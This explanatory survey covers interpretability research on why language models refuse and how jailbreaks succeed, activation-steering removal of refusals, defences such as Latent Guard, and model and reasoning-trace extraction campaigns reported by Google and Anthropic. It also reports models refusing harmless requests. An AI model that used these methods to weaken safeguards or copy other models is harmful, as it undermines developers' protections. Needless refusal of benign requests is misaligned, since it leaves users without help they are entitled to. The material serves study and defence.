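
As a language model reads a prompt, each layer represents each token as a list of numbers, usually thousands of them. Suppose there were only two. If harmless requests average (1, 2) and harmful ones average (4, 3), the arrow from the first average to the second is (3, 1). Researchers call this arrow a direction and write it as

v = μ_harmful − μ_harmless,

where each μ is an average. The further a request's numbers lie along the arrow, the more strongly the model appears to represent it as harmful.

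A direction found this way might only reflect some accident of the examples, such as harmful requests being shorter. To find out whether it affects behaviour, researchers change the model's activity along the direction and see what the model writes. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports this test on 13 open-weight chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. One Gemma model, asked for the health benefits of yoga, replied that the information could be dangerous. The paper also reports that this kind of explanation can be used to weaken refusals of harmful requests.

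These experiments show that the direction influences refusal, but they do not show what it represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal itself.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it. The researchers found one direction that separates harmful from harmless requests and another that separates refused from accepted ones. They asked three models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the right answer is "No". Pushing the model along the harmfulness direction made it start answering "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer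 at "No". If the two directions represented the same thing, both pushes should have had the same effect. In Llama 2, the directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

The distinction helps explain why models sometimes refuse harmless requests. Llama 2 refused such requests even though their harmfulness scores were low, so something other than harmfulness, perhaps an alarming word, must have triggered the refusals.

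### One explanation for all jailbreaks, or one for each?

In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) argue for local explanations of why jailbreaks succeed over global ones, which hold that jailbreaks work by weakening or strengthening the same few concepts. They think different jailbreaks may act on different concepts, and that a jailbreak that works for one kind of harmful request may fail for another.

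Arditi and colleagues offer some support for the global view. In a small Qwen model, they found that one jailbreak reduced activity along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request, while random text of the same length left it high. But they tested only one jailbreak on one model, and they say their findings don't give a full account.

The evidence that jailbreaks work by making requests look harmless is weaker. Kumar and Ahuja cite *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) for this idea, but that paper found no clear link between how much a jailbreak reduced a request's apparent harmfulness and how often it succeeded. In one Qwen model, a jailbreak that reduced apparent harmfulness relatively little still succeeded 96.88% of the time. Kumar and Ahuja also cite a 2023 finding by Zou and others that in 90% of successful jailbreaks, the model still represented the request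 as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that persuasion-based jailbreaks sometimes lowered the harmfulness score, while other jailbreaks lowered the refusal score and in some cases left the harmfulness score high.

Researchers also disagree about how many refusal directions there are. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Wollschläger and others that found families of directions that can control refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts. Some prompts were harmful, while others were incomplete, asked for something the model couldn't do, or were harmless but likely to be refused. In Gemma 2, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost unrelated.

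Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. The choice of direction mainly affected how it refused, for example by citing a policy or by asking for missing information. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to trace this to a core set of features shared by many kinds of refusal and more specialised features that shape the style.

Both views could be right, since refusals may depend on a fairly simple common mechanism that jailbreaks interfere with in different ways. A global explanation would then describe what changed in the end, and a local one would describe how a particular prompt caused that change.

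### How LOCA explains a single jailbreak

Kumar and Ahuja's method, LOCA, takes a plain harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version of it that the model answers. It then searches for the smallest set of internal changes that makes the model refuse the jailbreak too.

Each change affects one concept at one token. The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, so a person can try to read them by looking at the texts that activate them. LOCA takes the strength of the concept from the refused prompt and copies it into the jailbreak, leaving everything else at that token as it was. (Jailbreaks are often longer than the plain request, so LOCA repeats or skips tokens of the plain request until the lengths match.)

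To choose a change, LOCA estimates how much each one would bring the first word of the model's reply closer to a refusal. The estimate is

d = [∇KL · v] × [(h_o − h_j) · v],

where v is the concept's direction, h_o and h_j are the activity at the matching tokens of the original request and the jailbreak, and KL measures how far apart the model's predictions for the first word are. The first bracket says how fast KL rises as the concept gets stronger, and the second says how much stronger the concept is in the refused prompt. If they are −0.5 and 2, copying the concept across should lower KL by 1. A concept with 0.2 and −3 should lower it by only 0.6, so LOCA would choose the first. It makes that change, recalculates every estimate and chooses again, because one change can alter the effect of the next.

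Kumar and Ahuja drew their test cases from 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 methods. They kept the pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak, and allowed up to 20 changes per pair. The averages below come from layers where LOCA generally succeeded.

| Model | Eligible pairs | Average changes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 225 | 6 to 8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 438 | 9 |
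| Qwen3 8B | 222 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 334 | 12 |

The headline figure of six changes therefore applies only to Llama. The number of cases behind these averages is also unclear. The paper says it tested 140 of the Gemma 3 pairs because of limited computing power, but the caption to its main results gives 50 requests.

Two older methods, by Lee and others and by Yeo and others, usually failed to restore refusal even after 20 changes. Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt both, since neither was designed to explain individual jailbreaks. The older methods average their estimates over all tokens and choose all concepts at once. LOCA makes estimates for individual tokens and recalculates after each change, and in tests on Gemma 2 it did worse when either feature was removed.

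### How much does a LOCA explanation explain?

In LOCA, a refusal counts as restored when the first word of the reply matches the first word of the original refusal. This test can be wrong, because a reply can open like a refusal and then comply. In 10.0% of the Llama pairs and 5.5% of the Gemma 2 pairs, the refusal and the successful jailbreak already began with the same word. Kumar and Ahuja also used an automatic grader to check the full replies for 50 Llama cases, and LOCA again did better than the older methods. But they ran this check after all 20 changes, so the claim that about six changes are enough still depends on the first-word test.

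The search also has many possible changes to choose from. In one worked example, the jailbreak was more than 600 tokens long and the autoencoder had over 125,000 concepts, which gives tens of millions of options at each step. Several quite different small sets of changes might therefore restore the same first word, and LOCA reports only the one it finds. The paper has no control in which the changes are random. Kumar and Ahuja did try matching tokens between the two prompts at random, and this worked about as well as the usual matching. They suspect that most tokens in a refused request carry similar safety information, so it hardly matters which one LOCA copies from.

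In the same example, a role-play jailbreak had got Llama to help with an illegal purchase. Two changes restored the refusal. One strengthened a concept active on harmful requests, and the other weakened a concept associated with harmless requests for code. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the jailbreak hid the harm and made the request resemble ordinary programming. This is plausible, but when they applied LOCA to an earlier stage of the model's processing, restoring the refusal took five changes. The last one strengthened a concept linked to harmless questions, which should have made a refusal less likely. They think they probably misinterpreted that concept.

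LOCA shows that a few targeted changes can undo a jailbreak's effect on the first word of the model's response. This doesn't yet establish the local view, that each jailbreak needs its own explanation, because the paper doesn't report how often the same concepts recur across jailbreaks. If the same few concepts restored refusal in most cases, a global explanation would work nearly as well.

### Attribution graphs

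An attribution graph shows which internal features are active for a prompt and estimates how strongly each one influences the others. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) compares the graphs of harmless prompts with those of jailbreak attempts. The jailbreak experiments cover only Llama 2 7B, and none of the interventions worked, although the abstract refers to several models and to interventions that made them more robust.

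Four of 30 jailbreak attempts succeeded. Success had a correlation of 0.461 (p = 0.010) with path rerouting, which measures how much the strongest chains of influence change. The three other measures of how the graphs differed, including the number of features that the jailbreak suppressed, had no significant relationship with success. Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks go around a model's safety features without switching them off.

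Four successes are little evidence for this conclusion, and when the researchers included more of the model's layers, the correlation fell to 0.213 and was no longer significant. They attribute the drop to poor reconstruction of the model's activity in the added layers. But according to their figures, the two worst-reconstructed layers in the model, where the reconstruction captured only 21% and 44% of the variation, were both in the original analysis. They also tried 500 more pairs in which the harmless and harmful prompts were about unrelated topics. The graphs for these pairs had so little in common that path rerouting was zero every time.

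Wagle and colleagues then switched off the three features that had grown most in each successful jailbreak, but this restored refusal in none of the four cases. The result is compatible with LOCA's because the methods differ. LOCA chooses changes by their predicted effect on the reply, and a very active feature can have little influence. LOCA can also make up to 20 changes, and it copies values from a prompt that the model refused. Still, the failure suggests that removing the most conspicuous features may not repair a model.

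### What an attacker gains

An attacker needs a model's weights to change its internal activity, so Arditi and colleagues' findings are mainly useful against open-weight models. Attackers could already remove these models' refusals by fine-tuning, but Arditi and colleagues' approach is simpler and cheaper, and needs no examples of harmful answers. Their main comparison was with jailbreaks that work through the prompt, which need less access, so it doesn't show how much the explanation helps an attacker who already has the weights.

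Some models show users their safety reasoning, and other researchers have reported that attackers can exploit this reasoning to weaken refusals. Closed models that show their reasoning are also at risk, because anyone who can read the reply can read the reasoning. The company can hide the reasoning, which would also make the model harder to copy, but honest users would then have less information about why the model refused a reasonable request.

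It is less clear whether LOCA's explanations would help someone write a better jailbreak. LOCA finds changes that restore refusal, and Kumar and Ahuja don't test this use. The explanations might help, since knowing which concepts a successful prompt altered could suggest what the next prompt should alter. An attacker would still have to find wording that alters those concepts, and could search for it by trial and error without any explanation.

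### Should researchers publish these findings?

Arditi and colleagues argue for publishing their work. They accept that it makes removing refusals from open-weight models slightly easier, but believe it "does not substantially alter the risk profile" of releasing such models, because people already knew that fine-tuning could remove refusals. They also think policymakers need to know how fragile current safety training is. A government or company that believed a model would keep refusing harmful requests after release might allow the release of a model it would otherwise keep closed.

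Wagle and colleagues also published their work, but say they left the most successful prompts out of their dataset. They argue that the attack strategies were already public and that the value to defenders outweighs the small added risk. This safeguard is weak because the paper prints several prompts that worked.

The arguments against publishing this kind of research are mostly warnings from researchers who publish it. Wagle and colleagues concede that describing successful attacks could help someone build stronger ones. The paper on prompt-specific circuits and Barez and colleagues' survey, both discussed earlier, raise similar concerns, but none of the three works measures the harm.

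The strongest reason for caution is probably that nobody can repair an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. With ordinary software, a researcher can report a flaw privately and publish after the owner has fixed it. With an open-weight model, the owner can fix only the next model. The argument that each paper adds little risk also becomes less reassuring as papers accumulate, since several papers that each make an attack slightly easier can together put it within reach of many more people. Arditi and colleagues based their judgement partly on the limited danger of 2024 models, and they expected that danger to grow.

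Still, keeping the refusal direction secret would have done little to stop attackers from removing refusals by fine-tuning, which doesn't require knowing about it. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the finding and its evidence but withhold tools that make it easy to apply. Arditi and colleagues released their code, which helps others check the result but also saves attackers work.

### What defenders have built

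Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness direction into a detector called Latent Guard. It compares the model's activity on a new request with the averages for 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, using the score

Δ = average over layers of [cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)],

where h is the model's activity at the end of the request and cos is cosine similarity. If a request has an average similarity of 0.7 to the harmful examples and 0.5 to the harmless ones, its score is 0.2. Any positive score counts as harmful.

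They compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a separate language model trained to recognise unsafe text, on cases where the main model had made a mistake. Each cell gives the percentage that Latent Guard classified correctly, followed by the percentage for Llama Guard 3.

| Type of case | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks with computer-optimised text | 100.0 / 100.0 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100.0 / 97.8 |
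| Jailbreaks using persuasion | 41.6 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Jailbreaks using a template | 100.0 / 76.0 | 100.0 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Harmless requests the model refused | 100.0 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |
| Plain harmful requests the model answered | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |

Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in three. It adds almost no computation, because it uses values the model already computes. On Llama 2, it did worst on persuasive prompts, which would be expected if some of them lower the harmfulness score itself. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to lower the score deliberately, but these tests don't include such an attacker.

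Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores for these requests hardly changed, so Latent Guard would still flag the requests. Latent Guard could therefore protect a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without it.

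Other defences use internal concepts to change the model's behaviour directly. Kumar and Ahuja describe JBShield, which checks the model's activity for signs of harmful content and of a jailbreak, then shifts that activity to counter the attack. This approach may also block harmless requests, since Joad and colleagues found that pushing a model towards refusal made it refuse more of them. A defence that intervenes only after detecting an attack should avoid some of these refusals.

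Kumar and Ahuja hope LOCA's approach will lead to a defence, but LOCA isn't one yet because it needs the plain version of the request, and a company under attack sees only the jailbreak. It could help developers study jailbreaks that have already succeeded, and they could examine many of them because it takes only about seven seconds for 20 changes. No one has tested whether a model repaired using these explanations would resist new jailbreaks.

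## Copying a model from the explanations it gives

A customer of a closed service can't look inside the model, but can send it many inputs and train another model to give the same outputs. Security researchers call this model extraction. The copy may save its owner the cost of developing a model, or let an attacker practise before attacking the original. If the service also explains its outputs, each query reveals more about the model, and for the simplest models one explanation reveals almost all of it.

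### What one gradient reveals

Suppose a lender scores loan applicants with a linear model,

f(x) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 1,

where x₁ is income, x₂ is debt and x₃ is years in the current job, all in suitable units. An outsider knows that the model is linear and wants its three weights and the constant at the end.

If the lender returns only scores, the outsider can invent an applicant with a zero in every field, whose score of 1 is the constant. Applicants with a 1 in one field and zeros elsewhere score 3, −2 and 1.5, and subtracting the constant gives the weights 2, −3 and 0.5. That takes four queries, or d + 1 for a model with d inputs.

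If the lender also returns the gradient, one query is enough. In a linear model, the gradient for each input is its weight, so every applicant gets the explanation (2, −3, 0.5). An applicant with the values (4, 1, 2) scores 7. The values multiplied by their weights add up to 6, so the constant is 1. For a model with 1,000 inputs, the outsider needs one query instead of 1,001.

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) point out in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* that this still works when the model turns its score into a probability with a sigmoid function. The copier divides the gradient by f(1 − f), where f is the probability. If the probability is 0.8 and the gradient for one input is 0.32, the weight for that input is 0.32 / (0.8 × 0.2) = 2.

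### Networks with a hidden layer

Milli and colleagues also worked out how to copy a small neural network of the form

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ max(Aᵢ · x, 0).

Each of the network's h hidden units is either on or off for a given input, and only units that are on add their wᵢAᵢ to the gradient. For example, a network with two inputs might have two hidden units that add (2, 1) and (0, 3) when on. The gradient is then (2, 1) where only the first unit is on and (2, 4) where both are on. The difference, (0, 3), is the second unit's contribution.

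The method uses binary search along a line through the input space to find points where the gradient changes. At each point, it subtracts the gradient on one side from the gradient on the other. The difference can have the wrong sign because a unit may be switching on or off there, so a second step uses the model's predictions to determine the correct sign.

Milli and colleagues prove that this requires on the order of h log h queries, while predictions alone require at least the order of d × h. Ignoring constant factors, copying a network with 1,000 inputs and 50 hidden units would take about 200 queries instead of 50,000. The proof assumes that the units' weight vectors are linearly independent, so it doesn't cover networks with more hidden units than inputs. The paper leaves deeper networks as an open question.

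If the service returns precise scores, a copier can also estimate a gradient without an explanation, by changing each input feature slightly and observing how the prediction changes. This takes about d extra queries per gradient, where d is the number of input features. The explanation therefore saves queries but reveals nothing that more queries couldn't, so its value to the copier depends on how many queries the service allows.

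### Copying image classifiers

For larger networks, Milli and colleagues used a simpler method with no guarantee. They trained a copy to match the original's predictions and gradients at the same time, and compared it with a copy trained only on predictions. The original models were classifiers for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

| Classifier | Queries with gradients | Queries with predictions only |
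|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one layer | 1 | about 1,000 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 10 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 100 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 and ResNet-18 | about a tenth as many | (to reach 75% accuracy) |

The best-known result is in the second row, where the copy reached 95% accuracy. The gain was smaller for VGG11 and ResNet-18, the most complex networks in the experiment. The gain also depended on guessing the type of network correctly. When the researchers copied a VGG11 with a ResNet-18, the gradients helped very little. Smoothing the gradients, as some saliency tools do to make cleaner pictures, gave almost no protection against copying.

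Copying a model from gradients takes fewer queries partly because each gradient contains more numbers than a prediction. A gradient for an MNIST image has 784 numbers, one per pixel, so ten gradients contain at least 7,840 numbers. If each prediction gives a score for all ten digits, 1,000 predictions contain 10,000 numbers. The gradients were not obviously more informative per number, but they would still make a service that limits or charges for queries much easier to copy.

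Gradients also helped attackers who had no suitable images. With random noise as the input, ten gradient queries produced an 84% accurate copy of the convolutional MNIST network, while 10,000 prediction queries produced a 71% accurate copy.

These results are old and come from networks that are tiny by current standards. They are also hard to compare with the smaller gains that Yan and others found later, because Milli and colleagues counted the queries needed to reach a given accuracy, while Yan and others measured accuracy. A large saving in queries can correspond to a small gain in accuracy.

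### Copying from counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar input that would have led to a different outcome. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant with an income of 30,000 that it would have approved an income of 34,000. This is practical advice for the applicant, but it also gives someone trying to copy the bank's model a second labelled example, probably one close to the point where the decision changes from rejection to approval.

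Suppose the decision depends only on income and the bank rounds its advice up to the nearest thousand. One rejection then shows that the threshold is between 33,000 and 34,000. A copier who sees only approvals and rejections could find the threshold to within a thousand in about seven queries, by repeatedly halving the range from 0 to 100,000. With many inputs, the boundary is a surface instead of a point, and most invented applicants fall far from it. Examples near the boundary should therefore be more valuable.

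*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020) describes an attack on a service whose internals the copier can't see. The copier trains a substitute model on the service's predictions, the counterfactuals and the counterfactuals' outcomes. Some methods give several different counterfactuals for each input, in which case every query supplies several extra training examples.

### Copying an agent by watching it

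Someone can copy an agent from its behavior alone by recording enough states and actions and training a network to choose the same action in each state. This method is called imitation learning. In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) copied the policies of deep reinforcement learning agents this way, then used the copies to plan attacks on the originals.

In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, Chen, Guo and Zhang (2020) added a step before the imitation by training a classifier to recognise from an agent's actions which family of algorithms had produced it. They then imitated the agent with a model from the same family. The copies made attacks on the original agents significantly more successful. The method also worked on agents with watermarks, which are patterns that an owner plants in a model to prove that a copy is stolen.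 Chen and colleagues call this the first extraction attack on deep reinforcement learning, although Behzadan and Hsu's paper appeared a year earlier.

Both attacks copy an agent from its behaviour without using explanations, so no one has shown that the results for classifiers also hold for agents. In Wu and colleagues' attack, the attacker first makes the copy and then uses it to produce the explanation.

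Explanations might still help a copier in some cases. If a robot's controller computed its commands as a weighted sum of its sensor readings, the gradient of each command would reveal the weights, as it does for the lender. A ranking of critical time steps could show the copier which moments need the most recordings.

An explanation of a whole policy is a rough copy of it. Shefin and colleagues' graph of their agent, for example, correctly predicted most of its actions. An owner who publishes a more accurate graph, or a decision tree that plays nearly as well as the agent, gives the copier a working substitute without any training. To measure how much the explanation helps the copier, researchers would need to compare it with an imitation trained on recordings of the same agent, which anyone watching the agent could make.

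### Why a reasoning trace can teach more than an answer

Attackers copy a commercial language model by distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a more capable "teacher". They can't reconstruct the teacher weight by weight from its replies because it is far too large. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling another company's model without permission is an extraction attack.

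The student usually learns by predicting the teacher's text one token at a time. Its training minimises

L = −(1/N) Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the question, y₁ to y_N are the tokens of the teacher's reply and π is the student's probability for each one. Take 17 × 24 again. If the reply is only "408", the student has to get from the question to the answer in one go, and nothing in the training example shows how. If the reply first works out 17 × 20 and 17 × 4, the student practises two easier products and an addition. It also learns to write such steps for new questions, where each one gives it a partial result to build on.

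In distillation, the teacher's reasoning trace has to be right about the problem, but it doesn't have to show how the teacher reached its answer. The student can learn correct steps even if the teacher's network didn't use them. Most other explanation-based attacks fail when the explanation is wrong about the model.

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) cites a project called O1 Journey, in which a model trained on only tens of thousands of reasoning traces outperformed o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. This shows that a useful set of traces can be fairly small, but not how well the same model would have done if trained on the answers alone.

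To measure the explanation gain, an experimenter would train three copies of one student model on the same questions. The first would get only the teacher's answers, the second the answers with summaries of the reasoning, and the third the answers with full traces. In an invented example where the copies scored 40%, 52% and 60% on new problems, full traces would add 20 points over answers alone, but replacing them with summaries would remove only 8 of those points. Because a trace is much longer than an answer, the experimenter would also have to decide whether to give each copy the same number of questions or the same amount of text.

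Research on altered traces provides some indirect evidence. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) compared students trained on ordinary traces with students trained on traces altered to teach less, at settings where the teacher was equally accurate. The students trained on altered traces did significantly worse, so the content of the traces affects what students learn. But altered traces can also actively harm a student, so this comparison doesn't show that training on ordinary traces is better than training on answers alone.

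### Google's account of extraction from Gemini

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini output its full reasoning traces. Google usually gives users a summary of these traces instead. Google's analysts inferred from the range of questions that the attackers wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

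Google says that its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the traces. It also says that they "lowered the risk", which leaves open whether some traces got out. The report does not identify who was behind this campaign, and says only that extraction attempts come from researchers and private companies around the world.

### Anthropic's accounts of extraction from Claude

Later the same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) named three Chinese developers and accused them of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the developers got around this by using services that resell access.

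| Company | Exchanges claimed | Main targets | Stated grounds for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive replies | coordinated traffic, shared payment methods, request metadata traced to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning and tool use, coding, computer use, vision | request metadata matching public profiles of senior staff |
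| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and tool use | request metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its product plans |

Only some of the exchanges in this total were attacks through explanations. MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of them, and Anthropic doesn't list reasoning traces among MiniMax's targets. Anthropic says that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out, and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's traces in a later phase. Anthropic doesn't say how many exchanges used either technique.

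Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* describes a June letter to two US senators in which Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total from May to July at over 151 million. To capture reasoning, each request in this campaign included a fixed instruction to write out the reasoning before the answer. Anthropic says the results helped train three versions of Alibaba's Qwen models.

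The same report says that Moonshot forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's replies as coming from its Kimi model, and saved some of the exchanges for training. It relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) adds that the report attributes over 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July and over 3.4 million to Zhipu in June and July. Zhipu put 770,609 exchanges through a process for extracting and cleaning up Claude's traces in ten days.

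### What outsiders can check

The prompts, account records and network data behind these claims belong to Anthropic, so outsiders can't repeat the attribution. Anthropic says other companies in some cases saw the same actors on their platforms, and that it shared technical indicators with AI developers, cloud providers and authorities.

Some of the evidence is stronger on whether accounts worked together than on who ran them. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that the fixed instruction allowed Anthropic to treat the Alibaba exchanges as one coordinated effort, but the instruction alone doesn't identify Alibaba. Reselling services also mix traffic from different customers, which makes it harder to count one company's exchanges accurately. In February, Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts and combined distillation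 with unrelated requests, and in September it found DeepSeek and Xiaomi traffic on accounts from a pool that Alibaba used.

The account figures for Alibaba are also hard to reconcile. The June letter mentions almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, while the September report describes a pool of nearly 5,000, a second pool of unstated size, and a daily peak that came from more than 3,500 accounts.

The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an alert on 8 September that, according to Exame, named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. Anthropic's September report names five of these six companies, plus Xiaomi and SenseTime. The alert only partly supports the report, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities and the agencies may have relied on them.

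The accused companies said little. Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*, reported that CNN had asked DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot for comment, but quoted no reply. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. That article quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later named as well. Tian said that distillation is common across the industry and that Chinese companies had advanced through lawful data sources.

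China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the US alert on 9 September. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use. That defends distillation in general but doesn't address the claims about fake accounts and rerouted customers.

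Anthropic has an interest in the outcome too. It used the February disclosure to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, and the June letter to ask Congress to penalise the developers responsible. This is a reason to want independent confirmation, particularly of the claim that these developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Establishing that claim would take a comparison with a model trained without the copied material, not just a count of exchanges.

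### Hiding and summarising traces

Google and Anthropic both withhold full traces. Gemini's users usually get a summary. According to Anthropic, Claude's programming interface replaces the raw text with a reference that lets the service look up the trace later in the conversation. Developers of open-weight models can't withhold traces this way.

This secrecy harms honest users. Someone checking a long calculation may need a step that the summary leaves out. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) warns that summaries can introduce errors and hide key steps, which makes users trust the model less.

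Summaries probably also leak some useful reasoning. For example, "Split 24 into 20 and 4, multiply each by 17 and add the results" omits the intermediate results but still reveals the method. The attackers went to some trouble to get full traces, which suggests that they find summaries less useful. It is unclear how much less useful, because Google gives no figures on how well a student model can learn from its summaries.

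Hiding the trace also doesn't stop a user from asking the model to explain its answer. Anthropic's account of DeepSeek describes such requests. The reply may differ from the hidden trace, but a student model can learn from any correct explanation. A provider could prevent this only by stopping the model from ever showing its working, which would make it useless for teaching mathematics or reviewing code.

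Protections on the hidden text can fail too. Anthropic reports that Moonshot found a way to recover traces from the references Claude returned. It also reports that another developer tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but the developer used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Anthropic says it is introducing new protections against Moonshot's method.

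### Detecting mass querying

A single request for a worked solution looks the same whether it comes from a student or someone trying to copy the model. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar prompts about one narrow skill. It also uses classifiers to detect attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and has tightened identity checks for the educational, security research and start-up accounts that copiers exploited most often.

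Developers can detect a campaign while it is in progress. Anthropic says it found MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training its model, and saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of that version's release. Stopping a campaign is harder. When Anthropic banned the first pool of Alibaba accounts, the operators quickly moved to the second.

Small campaigns may be the hardest to catch. If tens of thousands of traces are enough to train a strong student model, a copier with 20,000 accounts could collect 50,000 by sending two or three requests from each account. The copier can also avoid querying the model. Anthropic says some developers buy saved conversations from reselling services, whose customers often don't know their conversations are saved.

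Monitoring has drawbacks for legitimate users. Stricter checks delay researchers, and to look for patterns across accounts, the provider must keep and analyse conversations that may contain personal data.

### Altering traces so that they teach less

Antidistillation methods let users see the reasoning but change it so that a student learns less from it. *Antidistillation Sampling* does this while the teacher is writing. For each possible next token, it uses a stand-in student to estimate how much training on that token would worsen a copy's performance, and then favours the harmful tokens. In simplified form, the adjusted probability is

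p′(token) ∝ p(token) · exp(λ · harm),

where p is the teacher's ordinary probability and λ sets the strength. Suppose the teacher would write "so" with probability 0.6 and "hence" with probability 0.4, and the estimated harm is 0 for "so" and 5 for "hence". With λ = 0.0316, "hence" rises to about 44%. With λ = 0.18, it rises to about 62%. The teacher still mostly chooses tokens that it considers likely, so a moderate λ should leave its answers correct.

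However, correct answers don't guarantee readable reasoning. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that this method sometimes switched to another language halfway through an English question, or reached the right answer through a string of meaningless fragments. *Hiding in Plain Sight* describes similar faults, including loops of repeated tokens. It also criticises a rival method, DOGe, for traces that suddenly change topic or repeat themselves in different words. Obvious damage makes the explanation useless to honest readers and alerts a copier that something is wrong. A method that ruins the text might also lower a student's score only by removing useful training material, which deleting the text would do just as well.

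Newer methods are designed to keep the text readable. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters* also adjusts the teacher's token scores, but is meant to produce fluent traces that are less valuable as training data. The method in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, called PART, rewrites the trace after the teacher finishes, so it can't affect the teacher's answer. Its tests included students with up to 32 billion parameters. *Hiding in Plain Sight* uses an explanation for defence. It applies research showing that a few sentences in a trace have an outsized effect on the reasoning that follows, in order to design changes that are harder to detect.

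A copier may be able to undo the damage by training the student further. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested students that trained on altered traces and then learned by trial and error, and concluded that such defences break easily. Its experiments with antidistillation sampling used a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters, a student with 0.5 billion and three strengths of alteration. The conclusion seems plausible for mathematics, where a program can check the student's answers and reward the correct ones, so that the student gradually unlearns faulty patterns from the traces. However, the models are far smaller than commercial ones, and the same recovery may be harder on tasks without a clear right answer.

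Altering traces also doesn't stop a copier who wants other kinds of output. Anthropic reported in February that some developers used Claude to generate tasks for reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek used it to grade answers. A student model trained this way learns from its own attempts, so it doesn't need the teacher's reasoning.

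## Personal data exposed by explanations and reasoning traces

Explanations and reasoning traces can expose personal data in two ways. An explanation may help an outsider work out that a particular person's record was in the training data. A reasoning trace may repeat data that a user or organisation gave the system for a task. Researchers have studied the first kind of leak mainly in classifiers and the second mainly in language models.

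### Was this person in the training data?

In a membership inference attack, an attacker who already has someone's record tries to determine whether a model was trained on it. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a rare disease, a successful attack would reveal that person's diagnosis.

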